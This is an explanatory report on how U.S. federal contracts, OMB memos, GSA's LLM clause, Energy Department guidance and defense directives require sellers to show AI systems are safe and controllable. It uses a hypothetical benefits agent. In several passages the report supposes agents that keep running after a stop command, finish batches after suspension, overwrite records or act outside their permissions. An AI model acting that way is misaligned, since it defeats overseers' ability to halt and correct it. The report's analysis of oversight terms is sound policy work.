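# Federal contract requirements for demonstrating that AI-enabled systems are safe and controllable

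## How a federal contract can require proof of safety

U.S. federal agencies get much of their artificial intelligence (AI) from private companies, usually by contract. Their reported use of AI more than doubled from 2023 to 2024, according to *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026), a review by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), the audit arm of Congress. Many of these purchases are AI-enabled systems, meaning products or services in which an AI model does part of the work. Such a system includes the software, hardware and people around the model. An agency can require the seller, as a condition of the sale, to show that the system is safe and that people can control it.

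Safety here means an acceptably low risk of serious harm in the conditions where the agency will use the system. Controllability is the degree to which authorized people can direct a system, keep it within its assigned limits, override it, stop it and undo what it did. A controllable system can still be unsafe, because a program that obeys every stop command can do a lot of damage before anyone gives one. A safe system may also offer little control, as with a harmless translation tool that has no stop command. Assurance is justified confidence, based on evidence, that a system has a stated property in stated conditions of use, so a buyer can lack assurance that a system is safe even when it is.

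The Defense Department's ethical principles for AI, set out in McCarter's *Flag On The Field* (2026), a law firm's survey of the field, contain versions of these ideas. Under "Reliable", the department commits to testing and assurance within "explicit, well-defined uses". Under "Governable", it wants to be able to disengage or deactivate systems that show unintended behavior. Defined uses matter because a claim of safety means little until someone fixes the operating envelope: the tasks, users, data, permissions and surroundings for which the agency specifies and tests the system.

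### The rulebook and the ways around it

Most federal purchases follow the Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR). It took effect in 1984 and nobody has fully rewritten it since, as Ross Nodurft, head of a technology trade group, notes in FedScoop's *The government is asking industry to help rewrite how it buys technology* (2026). Agencies add their own supplements, including the Defense Department's DFARS and one from the General Services Administration (GSA), which runs shared purchasing catalogs for the rest of the government. These regulations supply the standard terms, called clauses, that a contracting officer (the official who can commit the government's money) puts into a contract. For instance, DFARS clauses require a company whose AI system handles sensitive defense information to put 110 security controls in place.

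Changing the FAR requires a formal rulemaking with public comment. An agency can act sooner through a class deviation, which authorizes it to depart from the regulations for a whole class of contracts before any rulemaking ends. Nearly the whole FAR is now applied through deviations. An executive order of April 2025 started a rewrite, the FAR Council (the interagency body that maintains the regulation) posted model text, and virtually all agencies adopted it, according to the law firm Wiley's *FAR Council Issues Second Round Of FAR Overhaul Proposed Rules* (2026). FedScoop's *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* reported that GSA also used a class deviation, within its own supplement, to issue an AI clause in autumn 2026.

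This makes the rulebook hard to read at the moment. McCarter's survey, from March 2026, gives the 15 safeguards in FAR 52.204-21 as the minimum for an AI contractor. But at the Commerce Department, Bradley, in *Procurement Memorandum 2026-06*, instructed contracting officers to leave that clause out of new contracts from January 15. (The safeguards may well survive under another number, since the same memorandum moves much of the security material to a different part of the FAR.)

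The preference for commercial products is probably the most consequential rule for AI. By statute, agencies must buy commercial products and services where these meet their needs, and they buy them on terms close to those that private customers get. The rewrite would strengthen this preference. National Law Review's *RFO Round Two* (2026) describes a proposed Part 12, the part on commercial buying, that drops the long omnibus clause that now collects many of the required terms. The rules for each clause would state whether it applies to commercial purchases, and an agency would generally need a deviation to add any other clause, including an AI safety clause of its own.

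Menaka Kalaskar of Palantir, a large software contractor, raised this point at a listening session on GSA's draft clause. She argued that the draft's terms departed from customary commercial practice and so conflicted with the 1994 statute behind the preference, according to FedScoop's *Despite revisions, GSA’s proposed AI acquisition rule still falls short, stakeholders say*. Her argument has some force against standard clauses but less against a specification, because the statutory mandate covers products that meet the agency's needs, and the agency decides what it needs. If it needs a stop function and a log of every action, a product without them does not qualify, even if it sells well elsewhere. But the agency must avoid limiting competition unnecessarily, and a seller could challenge a requirement on that ground.

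The company that sells an AI-enabled system often did not make the model inside it. Flowdown, the prime contractor's duty to pass a contract term on to its subcontractors, can extend a requirement to the model's maker only if the maker has a subcontract. A company that publishes a model for anyone to download may have no relationship with the government, an objection that commenters raised to GSA's draft (FedScoop, *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show*). In that case, the prime contractor has to produce the safety evidence itself or do without that model.

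Some agencies can also avoid most of these rules by signing "other transaction" agreements, which Congress authorized them to use and the FAR does not govern. GAO found agencies using such agreements to develop more advanced AI. Few standard clauses apply by default, so the parties negotiate testing, access to records and the right to shut the system off. These agreements may produce better evidence of safety than FAR contracts if the agency has good engineers, but they may produce none if the agency is in a hurry.

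### Who owes the duty

A memo from the White House budget office (the Office of Management and Budget, OMB) binds agencies but not companies. OMB's April 2025 memo, M-25-22, strongly encourages agencies to use performance-based contracts for AI, and McCarter expects sellers to face negotiated terms on error rates, availability and limitations as a result. A seller has to meet such a term only once a contracting officer writes it into the contract. Memos also change from one administration to the next. The Biden-era M-24-18 made agencies require transparency documentation for AI in certain circumstances, but M-25-22 replaced it and addressed different problems, according to the *Yale Journal on Regulation*'s blog Notice & Comment.

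A contract clause can require the seller to show that its system is safe. If the seller fails to do so, the government has a claim for breach, and a seller that knowingly misstates its compliance risks fraud liability under the False Claims Act. A voluntary promise, such as a developer's published policy on testing its own models, is one the developer can change, and it ordinarily gives the agency no contractual claim unless the contract incorporates it.

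### One purchase, step by step

A hypothetical benefits agency wants an agent, an AI system that takes actions through tools rather than only producing text. The agent will read change-of-address requests, update the records and write back to the claimant.

The purchase starts with the requirement, in which the agency writes down what it needs. Limits and controls are easiest to settle at this stage. The requirement can state that the agent may change an address but never a bank account, that a supervisor can halt it, and that staff can reverse any change within a day. While it surveys the market, the agency can ask vendors what tests they have run and which failures they know about.

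The agency next publishes a solicitation, or request for offers, which lists the safety evidence that every offer must contain and explains how the agency will judge it. The solicitation's wording may soon matter more. Under the proposed rules, an offer would have a "deficiency" when it fails to conform to a material term of the solicitation, according to National Law Review's *5 FAR Overhaul Changes Government Contractors Should Watch* (2026). The older definition also covered combinations of weaknesses that made the risk of failure unacceptable. An agency that wants to reject offers that lack a test report would therefore be wise to make the report a material term. A seller would supply a missing report in negotiations rather than through a clarification, since Bradley's memorandum bars the use of clarifications to cure deficiencies or material omissions.

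Officials evaluating offers can read test reports and watch the system work. Guidance from the Commerce Department (2026) recommends oral presentations and technical demonstrations to guard against written proposals of unknown origin. For the benefits agent, evaluators could give it requests that the seller has never seen and press stop halfway through a batch.

The terms become binding when the agency awards the contract. FAR 15.308, as quoted in a separate Notice & Comment post, calls for the selecting official to exercise independent judgment and document the tradeoffs. If the agency chose a cheaper offer with weaker safety evidence, that record should show why. The proposed rules would make fixed-price, performance-based contracts the default, according to ExecutiveGov's *FAR Council Seeks Comments on FAR Parts 16, 17, 35 Overhaul* (2026). A seller working for a fixed price has little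 reason to run tests the contract does not name, so the agency has to settle the test plan before it signs.

When the seller delivers the system or opens access to it, the agency can ask for an exact version number, the configuration, the test records for that version, and instructions for stopping the agent and restoring records. The seller, the government or an outside laboratory then tests the system. The FAR already has two clauses for "first article" approval, one for contractor testing and one for government testing, under which a seller must show that an early unit meets the contract's requirements before the government accepts the rest.

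Acceptance is the government's formal acknowledgment that the delivery meets the contract. The agency has the most leverage at this point because it can still refuse the delivery. Payment normally follows acceptance, but the agency can hold back part of it until the agent has run for some months without a serious failure. If the agency pays by usage, which the proposed rules would make easier for cloud services, it can tie each month's bill to that month's error rate.

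### A property, evidence of the property, and a process

Suppose the agency cares most about being able to stop the agent. Its contracting officer could write any of these sentences:

> The system shall halt all actions within five seconds after an authorized user issues a stop command.

> Before acceptance, the Contractor shall deliver complete records of 500 stop tests on the delivered version, including every failure.

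> The Contractor shall repeat the stop tests before it releases any change to the model or to the agent's permissions.

A clause requiring an AI agent to stop within five seconds of a stop command sets a requirement for the system itself. If the agent keeps running for a minute, the seller is in breach, regardless of what its reports showed. But the agency may not find out until it actually needs to stop the agent.

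If a contract requires only test records, a seller can meet that requirement by handing over honest records that show forty failures. An agency that wants to be able to reject the system because of those failures has to add a passing score to the contract and make acceptance depend on it.

The sentence about repeat tests requires a process, which has the advantage of covering versions of the model that do not exist yet. But a seller can comply fully and still release a change that fails the tests, because the sentence does not require the change to pass. Process terms are probably the easiest for a seller to agree to, since a company controls its own procedures far better than it controls what a model does. If an agency settles for process terms alone, the seller has to run the tests, but the agent may still fail to stop.

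### Why acceptance fits AI models badly

Ordinary acceptance depends on an inspector being able to compare a finished product with its description. With conventional software, an engineer can often trace a requirement to the code that implements it. A machine-learning model, as GAO describes it, infers its own rules from data, so there may be no line of code for a requirement such as "never change a bank account". The agency therefore has to judge the model by testing it. GAO says the test data should be representative of the data as a whole and large enough to produce statistically relevant results.

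The agent may also do two different things when given the same letter twice. One good demonstration therefore shows that the agent can handle the request, but not that it will do so reliably. A workable acceptance term states a success rate over many runs and defines what counts as a failure.

First-article testing makes sense because later units copy the early one. But agencies told GAO that they buy AI as a service, in which the vendor supplies capabilities and outputs on an ongoing basis. The vendor of a hosted service can replace the model at any time, leaving the agency with test records for a system it no longer uses. Performance can also decline when the vendor changes nothing, for example because incoming requests stop resembling the training data. A single acceptance at the start cannot cover either case, so the contract needs to provide for later tests.

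Agencies are not yet learning much from each other about how to write such terms. GAO studied 13 AI acquisitions at four agencies and found that none of the four systematically collected lessons learned, including lessons about testing requirements. Officials at all four said this was because their policies did not require it. Thirteen acquisitions are too few to generalize from.

### AI in the Federal Acquisition Regulation

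The FAR appears to have no clause specifically on the safety or controllability of the AI that agencies buy, though general tools such as specifications, inspection and first-article tests apply to AI as they do to other products. The FAR overhaul is not an obvious opportunity to add one. Under the 2025 executive order, the FAR should keep only provisions that are required by statute or otherwise necessary for simplicity and usability, effective procurement, or economic or national security. A safety clause could qualify on security grounds, but its supporters would have to show that it is necessary. According to Mondaq's *FAR Council Begins Rulemaking To Implement FAR Overhaul*, the order also requires non-statutory requirements to expire, so a safety clause not required by statute would have an expiration date.

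By September 18, 2026, the council had published eight of its 12 planned rules, with no date for final versions. Calls for common standards followed in October. On October 27, Federal News Network's *Industry, legal experts urge FAR Council to set standards for AI* (2026) pointed out that no acquisition rule governs how agencies may use AI to evaluate bids. The issue had already reached court. National Law Review's *Government Use of AI to Evaluate Proposals Comes Under Scrutiny* (2026) recounts a case over an Army contract in which the Court of Federal Claims ordered AI-generated evaluations of the bids into the record, although the Army denied relying on them. But a rule on evaluating bids would not require the seller of a benefits agent to prove that the agent stops.

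Nodurft's appeal in FedScoop, two weeks earlier, deals more directly with contract terms. He wants limits on how far agencies can tailor commercial clauses, so that a company selling one product to two agencies does not face two sets of rules. Kalaskar had made a related suggestion in the summer, that the government can put an AI clause in the FAR if it really needs one. Both speak for sellers, and uniform rules could just as well be light. Still, a common clause would spare sellers proving the same thing in a different format for every agency, and rules adopted after public comment are much harder to undo than a memo.

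## What civilian agencies now require of AI sellers

The FAR has no AI safety clause, so civilian agencies work from three OMB memos and clauses they write themselves. M-25-21 governs how agencies use AI, and M-25-22 governs how they buy it. M-26-04 covers the truthfulness and political neutrality of large language models (LLMs), the text-generating models behind chatbots and most agents. Of the agency-written clauses, GSA's probably has the widest reach, because agencies across the government buy through its contracts.

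### What the memos require

M-25-21 reserves its strictest duties for high-impact AI. *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2026), a letter from the Department of Energy to its contracting officers, describes this as AI whose output is a principal basis for decisions or actions with a significant effect on matters such as civil rights, access to essential services, human safety or critical infrastructure. The hypothetical agent that changes claimants' addresses would probably count as high-impact, since a claimant with a wrong address may stop receiving letters about benefits.

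Before an agency uses a high-impact system, it must test the system against expected real-world outcomes and complete an impact assessment. Once the system is running, the agency must monitor it for adverse effects, train its operators and keep it under human oversight, with a fail-safe against significant harm where practicable. It must also give affected people a way to appeal. The agency's chief AI officer can waive any of these practices for a particular application after finding in writing that the practice would increase overall risks to safety or rights, or would unacceptably impede critical operations.

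These duties fall on the agency, but it cannot carry out all of them without the seller. If a vendor hosts the model and keeps its workings private, the agency can test it only by sending it requests and studying the answers, or by giving the vendor test data and accepting the results. M-25-21 allows both methods. An impact assessment also depends on information held by the model's maker. GSA's *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), the March draft of its clause, required sellers to supply on request the information an agency needs for its M-25-21 assessment.

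An agency can assign someone to supervise the benefits agent, but the seller has to build the stop function that the supervisor would use. The agency remains responsible for staff training, appeals and waivers. A waiver releases only the agency from the memo, so a seller that has promised a stop function in its contract must still provide one.

M-25-22 brings these duties into contracts. It directed agencies to include certain terms when they buy AI, and GSA wrote its clause under that guidance, according to Mondaq's *GSA Delays Rollout Of AI Procurement Terms And Conditions* (2026). Its predecessor, M-24-18, gave agencies until December 1, 2024, to bring contracts for AI affecting rights or safety into line with OMB's risk practices, according to the copy in AGORA's *OMB Requirements for AI Acquisition in Government* (2024).

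M-26-04, issued in December 2025, requires agencies to write two "Unbiased AI Principles", truth-seeking and ideological neutrality, into every new solicitation and order for an LLM. The Department of Energy says that compliance is material to a seller's eligibility and payment, and that a violation can end the contract. Under M-25-21, a seller faces no comparable consequence if its system fails a safety test.

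### When GSA's clause applies

GSA clause 552.239-7001, "Basic Safeguarding of Data within Large Language Model Artificial Intelligence Systems", is now the main standard AI clause for sellers to civilian agencies. GSA issued it on September 28, 2026, and it took effect on October 19. Its title is about safeguarding data, so it would be a little unfair to judge it as a failed safety standard.

The clause applies when LLM functionality is a material feature of what the government is buying and government data goes directly into the LLM or comes out of it. *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*, an October alert from the law firm Wiley, lists agentic systems, chatbots and LLM-enabled document tools among the covered products. Unless the contracting officer decides otherwise, the clause is automatically removed from the contract if the contractor uses an LLM only in its own back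 office or if the LLM is incidental to the product.

The clause therefore covers the benefits agent, assuming that it runs on an LLM and the agency buys it through GSA. It does not cover a conventional statistical model that scores benefit claims for fraud, although such a model could easily count as high-impact under M-25-21. The March draft applied to AI capabilities of any kind. By restricting the clause to LLMs, GSA reduced paperwork for many sellers but left some of the government's most consequential software without even these terms.

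GSA's new solicitations have carried the clause since October 19, and contracting officers may add it to older contracts. The clause's status is less clear for the Multiple Award Schedule, GSA's catalog of standing contracts for commercial products. GSA first planned to add the clause in a March update of the Schedule's terms, then held it back after industry asked for more time. GSA also left it out of the June 4 update, according to Federal Schedules' *GSA MAS Refresh 32* (2026), and then scheduled it for the Refresh 34 update on November 6.

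On November 17, Legal 500's *GSA Finalizes New AI Contract Clause* (2026) still described adding the clause to the Schedule as a plan. It is uncertain whether GSA kept to its date, and existing Schedule contracts may well lack the clause in December. According to MeriTalk's *GSA's New AI Contract Safeguards Take Effect*, GSA amends those contracts through mass modifications, which it sends to many contractors at once. Formal rulemaking is also still to come, and GSA gave no dates for it when it issued the clause.

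### What the clause demands

**Flowdown.** The seller must pass applicable terms on to subcontractors that design, develop, deploy, operate or monitor the AI, but only to the extent that they handle government data. Bruce Andrews of the chipmaker Nvidia had argued for this in the summer, in a comment that FedScoop quoted: "Obligations should follow the data, not the model's authorship."

That rule works better for protecting data than for safety. A company that never sees government records cannot leak them. But the company that trained the model usually knows the most about how the model fails, and it may never handle government data if the seller runs a copy on the seller's own servers. The terms would then not apply to the developer, even if it had a subcontract. The seller must also make best efforts to investigate its AI subcontractors.

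**Notices.** Legal 500's *GSA's New AI Contracting Clause* (2026) lists several deadlines. A seller must give 30 days' written notice before a material change, such as replacing the LLM. If the provider retires the model, the seller must tell the agency within five business days of the provider's notice. The seller must report a material violation of the clause within 72 hours of actual knowledge, and an incident affecting government data in an LLM within 72 hours of discovery. After an incident, it must send daily updates until the matter is resolved and preserve records for 90 days.

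The seven-day notice relates most directly to safety. A seller has seven calendar days to report a material change that materially increases biased output, weakens safety guardrails or behavioral constraints, or makes the model's answers less accurate. If a provider relaxes the rule that stops the benefits agent from touching bank details, the agency should hear about it within a week. But the clause uses the word "material" twice to define what must be reported, and the seller is the first to judge whether each use applies.

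The 72-hour incident rule probably does not cover some AI failures, because it applies to incidents that may affect the confidentiality, integrity or availability of government data. An agent that overwrites a thousand correct addresses has arguably damaged the data's integrity, but one that sends a thousand claimants bad advice probably has not, so the agency might learn of the bad advice only from the claimants.

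**Government assessments.** The government reserves the right to run automated assessments of the LLM for bias, truthfulness, safety, unsolicited ideological content and any other factor it chooses. The March draft applied this right to the production system that government users have, which is a much better target for testing than a demonstration copy. It also required sellers to supply the interfaces needed for automated testing.

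An agency with good tests could learn a great deal by using its right to test. But the clause neither requires testing nor sets a passing score, and it does not supply tests that an agency lacks, such as one for what its AI agent does when a supervisor presses stop. The March draft listed safety among the factors without defining it.

**Suspension.** The government may suspend use of the LLM "at any time". In the June draft, suspension would have lasted only until the seller had satisfactorily addressed performance issues. The newer wording is stronger because an official can act without first proving a fault. But the right to suspend use doesn't ensure that the software stops quickly. The benefits agent could finish a batch of 400 changes after the contracting officer sends the letter.

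**Oversight and traceability.** The clause addresses controllability most directly by requiring sellers to give the government "commercially reasonable means to implement human oversight, intervention, and traceability". MeriTalk also reports that a system that works through intermediate steps, such as retrieving documents or taking actions, must provide a summary of the steps it records. Officials must be able to get this summary through the user interface, if there is one, and through a machine-readable audit trail. GSA specified that sellers do not have to explain the model's internal reasoning.

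A record of an agent's steps is useful because it could show, for example, that the agent opened a claimant's file, changed the address and then sent a letter. But the requirement covers only the steps that the system records, so a summary based on a sparse log will also lack detail.

The intervention term is even looser. The March version required simply "a means", and the later version added "commercially reasonable". A seller could plausibly comply with a pause button that takes a minute to work, if competing products have nothing faster. Neither version required the system to undo what it had done.

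**Accuracy.** The seller must use reasonable efforts to design, train and configure the LLM to answer factual questions accurately and objectively. It must also acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete. A seller that makes reasonable efforts has probably complied even if the model is mediocre.

**Documentation.** In March, GSA wanted sellers to provide, on request, existing commercial documentation on matters such as the system's decision logic, known limitations and performance metrics. This covered only existing documents, so it gave sellers no reason to run new safety tests. The June draft added an exception for trade secrets, according to Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026).

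The September clause requires sellers to provide guidance, documentation and technical capability when compliance depends on how the agency configures or deploys the LLM. Sellers show their own compliance through subcontract terms, records of due diligence and attestations from subcontractors. These attestations are self-attestations, signed statements by a company that it meets a requirement, and without an outside check they are weak evidence of how a model behaves.

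If the government terminates an order for cause, the seller is liable for the cost of decommissioning the system, up to 25% of the order's value. The March draft required the seller to pay all reasonable decommissioning costs, but only if the agency ended the contract over the Unbiased AI Principles, and not over other failures such as an AI agent losing thousands of records.

The remaining terms mostly cover data and ownership. Sellers must keep government data separate from other customers' data, store it only in approved places and delete it when the contract ends. They may not use it to train models for other customers without permission. Sellers retain ownership of their models, while the government owns its data and anything custom-built for it. The clause also overrides a seller's own commercial agreements where the two conflict, so a seller could not rely on terms of service that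 ban automated testing.

GSA removed metadata and logs from the definition of "Data Outputs", one of the two kinds of data the government owns, according to Mondaq's *GSA Issues Final Rule On Large Language Model Procurements* (2026). The change may matter for safety because investigators reconstructing what an AI agent did would want those logs first. The audit-trail term and the 90-day preservation rule should cover part of this need, but an agency that wants complete logs for longer would be wise to ask for them in the order.

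### How the clause changed from March to September

GSA published the second draft in the Federal Register on June 17, describing it as a way to gather feedback before issuing either a deviation or a formal rule, and took comments until August 3 (GSA's *General Services Acquisition Regulation; Acquisition of Information and Communication Technology* (2026)). Letson, Fuentes and Delmare (2026) pointed out in *GSA Proposes Sweeping AI Data Safeguarding Rules for LLM Contractors* that the draft's requirements applied to the whole LLM supply chain, including developers with no part in the prime contract.

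| Provision | March draft | June draft | September clause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Products covered | AI capabilities of any kind | Any LLM that processes government data | LLM is a material feature and directly receives or produces government data |
| Supply chain | Seller answers for its AI providers | Separate terms for four supply-chain roles | Flowdown to subcontractors that handle government data |
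| Foreign AI | Banned, including components | Component ban removed | Maximize U.S. systems; disclose changes made for foreign governments |
| Neutrality | Commercial efforts toward truthful, nonpartisan output | Detailed duties on truthfulness and neutrality | Reasonable efforts toward accuracy and objectivity |
| 72-hour incident notice | Any confirmed or suspected security incident | Any incident affecting contractors that handle government data | LLM incidents that may affect government data |
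| Suspension | Until the seller fixes performance issues | Until the seller fixes performance issues | At any time |
| Decommissioning costs | No cap | Capped | Capped at 25% of the order |

Most of the changes favor sellers, which is unsurprising after two rounds of comments largely from industry. The March draft also barred systems from refusing requests based on the seller's own policies. The change to the suspension right, however, is unfavorable to sellers.

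The March draft contained no strong safety tests, so industry did not have to negotiate them away. The draft's broader scope would have given the government the right to assess more systems, and its list of documents would have given agencies more documentation to review. But a seller could have complied fully without reporting any results on whether its system was safe.

### How the Energy Department turns a memo into contract text

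The Department of Energy issued its letter on May 8, 2026, to carry out M-26-04. The letter applies to purchases in which AI is a predominant function. It excludes national security systems and, for now, the management and operating contracts under which outside organizations run most of the department's laboratories.

When a purchase involves AI, the office that wants the system first completes an impact assessment. The office rates the impact as low, moderate or high and considers factors such as privacy, cybersecurity, human oversight and monitoring over the system's life. Before the department awards a contract for a high-impact system, it needs written concurrence from the chief AI officer, a legal review, cybersecurity approval and, where one applies, a privacy review.

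Contracting staff then turn this into a solicitation. The department tells them what it should contain:

- the intended use and the system's operational boundaries
- minimum thresholds for accuracy and performance
- a plan for bias testing and mitigation
- documentation of the model and its data
- security architecture and certifications
- procedures for managing and announcing updates
- evaluation criteria that cover responsible AI and the ability to reduce risk

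The first two items come close to an operating envelope and a requirement on the system itself. For the benefits agent, an officer could write that it may change only addresses and must do so correctly in 99.5% of a thousand test cases. But the letter leaves every number blank, so one office could set a demanding threshold and another an easy one, and both would comply.

The wording is also firmer for some requirements than for others. Officers "should" include the boundaries and thresholds, but they "will" insert the attached clause, "Ensuring Unbiased AI Principles", in covered contracts. A rushed officer is therefore more likely to omit the accuracy threshold than the neutrality terms. The system must undergo validation testing for accuracy, bias, security and robustness before it goes into operation, but the letter does not specify whether the seller, the department or a laboratory runs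 the tests.

Parts of the attached clause go well beyond neutrality. The seller must document known limitations and failure modes. On request, it must describe its adversarial testing before deployment, in which testers deliberately try to make a system misbehave. It must supply features for managing access, logging interactions and monitoring safeguards. It must also give advance written notice of changes likely to affect accuracy, neutrality or safety. The clause applies to subcontractors at every tier, whether or not they handle government data, so a model maker with a subcontract would have the same obligations.

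The department's remedies are more graduated than GSA's right to suspend. It can demand a corrective plan at the seller's expense. If that fails, it can withhold payment, suspend particular functions, record the failure in the seller's performance history or pursue termination. Withholding payment and suspending functions are separate remedies, and an agency that suspends a system under GSA's clause may still have to pay for it.

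The department's text is weak on AI agents. The contractor acknowledges that AI outputs are "advisory only" and that it will not represent them as replacing human judgment in government decisions with legal or significant effects. That works for a chatbot whose answers an official reads before deciding. But a system that changes an address in a record by itself has already acted, and calling its output advisory doesn't undo the change. The clause doesn't limit what an agent may do or require that its actions be reversible.

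### Property, evidence or process

M-25-21 places its duties on agencies, and those duties are processes. In this sorting of the GSA and Energy Department texts, processes are also the largest group of demands on sellers, though they make up less than half of the total.

| What the seller must provide or do | Text | Kind | Main subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| Means of oversight and intervention | GSA | Property | Controllability |
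| Audit trail with a summary of recorded steps | GSA | Property | Controllability |
| Separate data storage, open export formats | GSA | Property | Data |
| Attestations, due diligence records | GSA | Evidence | Data and supply chain |
| Disclosure of changes made for foreign governments | GSA | Evidence | Foreign influence |
| Guidance and documentation on configuration | GSA | Evidence | Compliance with the clause |
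| Reasonable efforts toward accurate answers | GSA | Process | Accuracy |
| Seven-day notice of weaker guardrails or worse output | GSA | Process | Safety and accuracy |
| Notice of replaced or retired models | GSA | Process | Continuity |
| Notice of incidents and violations | GSA | Process | Data |
| Limits on training, deletion at the end | GSA | Process | Data and ownership |
| Operational boundaries, accuracy thresholds | Energy | Property | Safety and performance |
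| Access controls, logging, monitoring features | Energy | Property | Controllability |
| Known failure modes, adversarial test information | Energy | Evidence | Safety |
| Bias testing, yearly re-verification | Energy | Process | Neutrality |
| Advance notice of significant changes | Energy | Process | Safety and neutrality |
| Free correction of inaccurate or biased output | Energy | Process | Accuracy and neutrality |

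By this grouping, three of the eleven GSA rows bear directly on safety or controllability, though a different grouping would change the count slightly. The government's rights to assess and suspend the LLM also help, but they do not require the seller to prove anything. Most of the clause concerns data, ownership and supply chains. Neutrality took up much of the drafts, but the seller now has to make only a reasonable effort to meet it.

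The evidence rows seem the most informative. Under GSA's clause, a seller's documents mainly show who handles government data and whether a foreign government has influenced the model. The Energy Department requires an account of known failures and adversarial testing, but a seller that did very little testing could comply by describing only that. For the benefits agent, neither text requires a record of even one stop test.

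### Whether a seller must prove anything before award

None of these texts appears to require a seller to show that its system is safe before it wins the contract. M-25-21 requires testing before use, but the agency is responsible for that testing, and use can begin months after award. GSA's clause sets terms for performing a contract, so a company competing for one only has to be prepared to accept them.

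The Energy Department comes closest to requiring test results with the offer. Its solicitations should include minimum thresholds and score sellers on their ability to reduce risk, and a contracting officer could use both to demand those results. But the submission that the letter calls "mandatory" is a plan for testing and mitigating bias, which describes tests the seller intends to run. The letter doesn't require the plan to cover an agent's failure to stop or actions outside its permissions.

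The impact assessment does not fill the gap. In most purchases, the department completes it before issuing the solicitation, when the winning product is still unknown. At that stage, officials can assess the dangers of letting software change claimants' records, but not how often a particular agent makes errors, unless they update the assessment after offers arrive. The letter allows updates, and the chief AI officer must concur before award for high-impact systems, so a skeptical officer could refuse to sign without seeing test results.

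An agency that wants proof before award can already require it in the solicitation. One argument for leaving the decision to each agency is that a safety test for an AI agent that handles benefits would make little sense for a translation tool. A common clause could still require every offer for a high-impact system to include test results for its intended use, and let the agency choose the tests. GSA could add this requirement in its upcoming formal rulemaking, but none of the drafts it has published so far goes that far.

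## What defense contracts require, and what Congress has proposed

The Defense Department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, buys mostly under its own rules. Those rules are strictest for weapons that can choose their own targets. Before the department fields most of these weapons, it has to test them realistically and get approval from some of its most senior officials. For other AI-enabled systems, such as a hypothetical agent that orders spare parts for the Army, the department has a brief, general testing requirement and much longer rules on security.

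Like OMB's memos, most of the rules bind the department's own staff and apply to a company only through its contract. In the table below, "binding" means a rule is in force. "Pending" means Congress or the president has ordered a rule that contracts do not yet contain, and "proposed" means the measure is still a bill or an amendment.

| Measure | Status | Main subject | Route to a contractor |
|---|---|---|---|
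| Directive 3000.09 | Binding on the department; revision pending | Autonomy in weapons | Specifications, tests, senior approval |
| Instruction 8430.01 | Binding on the department | Software, including AI-written code | Contract terms, evidence for use on defense networks |
| October 2026 guidance | Binding policy with adaptable wording | Truthfulness and neutrality of LLMs | Solicitation and contract text |
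| Fiscal 2026 act, section 1532 | Binding on the department | AI from certain foreign makers | Ban on purchase and use |
| Fiscal 2026 act, section 1513 | Pending | AI security | Future DFARS requirements |
| Fiscal 2026 act, section 1533 | Pending | Assessment of AI models | Future department-wide framework |
| Banks–Gillibrand bill | Proposed | Security and model behavior | Regulations on reporting |
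| Gillibrand's S. 4656 | Proposed | High-consequence military AI | Contract clause, approval before deployment |
| Fiscal 2027 authorization bills | Proposed as of October; later status uncertain | Autonomous systems, insider threats | Depends on the final text |

### Autonomy in weapons

Ashton Carter, then deputy secretary of defense, issued Directive 3000.09 in November 2012. It was last updated in January 2023, according to the Congressional Research Service (2026). The directive defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further input from an operator. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only targets that an operator has selected.

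The central standard in the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) is that a weapon's design must let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". They can exercise that judgment when deciding when, where and why to use the weapon, so a person need not approve every shot. For example, a commander who sets an autonomous interceptor to guard a base for an hour may meet the standard even if nobody approves the individual engagements.

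Other parts of the directive are easier for a contracting officer to turn into tests than the word "appropriate." A weapon must complete its engagements within the time and area that the commander intended. If it can't, it must break off or request more input from an operator. Trained operators must be able to understand its controls, see its status and switch its functions on and off. A specification could require the interceptor to stop engaging within two seconds of leaving a ten-kilometer zone, which the department could check on a test range.

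The directive also requires the department to check that the hardware and software match the specification (verification) and suit the intended use (validation). The department must then test the weapon under realistic conditions, including against an enemy who adapts, and test it again if the system later changes, for instance through machine learning. GSA's clause requires only notice of a material change.

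Most autonomous weapons also need senior approval before formal development and again before fielding. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part both times. The under secretary for research and engineering joins them before development, and the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment joins them before fielding. Semi-autonomous weapons are exempt, as are some defensive autonomous weapons, such as operator-supervised systems that protect a base against a sudden mass attack. The deputy secretary can waive the review when the military need is urgent.

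The program office has to write the interceptor's time limits, controls and tests into the contract, and it needs the builder's test data to get the weapon through senior review. Even if the company delivers everything in its contract, the reviewers could reject the weapon because they want more evidence. A well-drafted contract would specify in advance who pays for the extra tests.

On June 5, 2026, President Trump signed a national security memorandum, NSPM-11, that gave the department 90 days to update the directive and ordered a review every year after that, according to *Defining Autonomy*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington research group. The update was still pending when Just Security published *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* in July. The deadline passed in early September, and the department does not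 seem to have published a new text, so the 2023 version probably still governs. Yearly reviews could complicate multiyear contracts, because a weapon might meet the version in force when the contract is signed but fail the one in force when the weapon is fielded.

NSPM-11 also contains provisions on vendor accountability and contract requirements, which the consulting firm ML Strategies urged defense contractors to assess.

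The definitions matter because they determine which weapons get the senior review. *Just Security* pointed out that some weapons can already operate fully autonomously, but that the military fields them as semi-autonomous through doctrine and policy alone. Policy is a weak safeguard because an operator could use the autonomous mode without modifying the weapon. A contract could provide a stronger one by requiring the seller to lock out that mode before delivery and prove that the lock works.

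CSIS raised a broader problem with software that is not part of any single weapon. An AI model that ranks targets for a human to approve may never fire anything, so it could fall outside the directive's testing and review requirements even though its errors determine whom the military strikes. CSIS proposes treating the kill chain, the sequence of steps from finding a target to striking it, as a weapon system in its own right. The proposal seems sound for such models, but it would also subject a lot of ordinary intelligence software to a slow review unless its scope were carefully defined.

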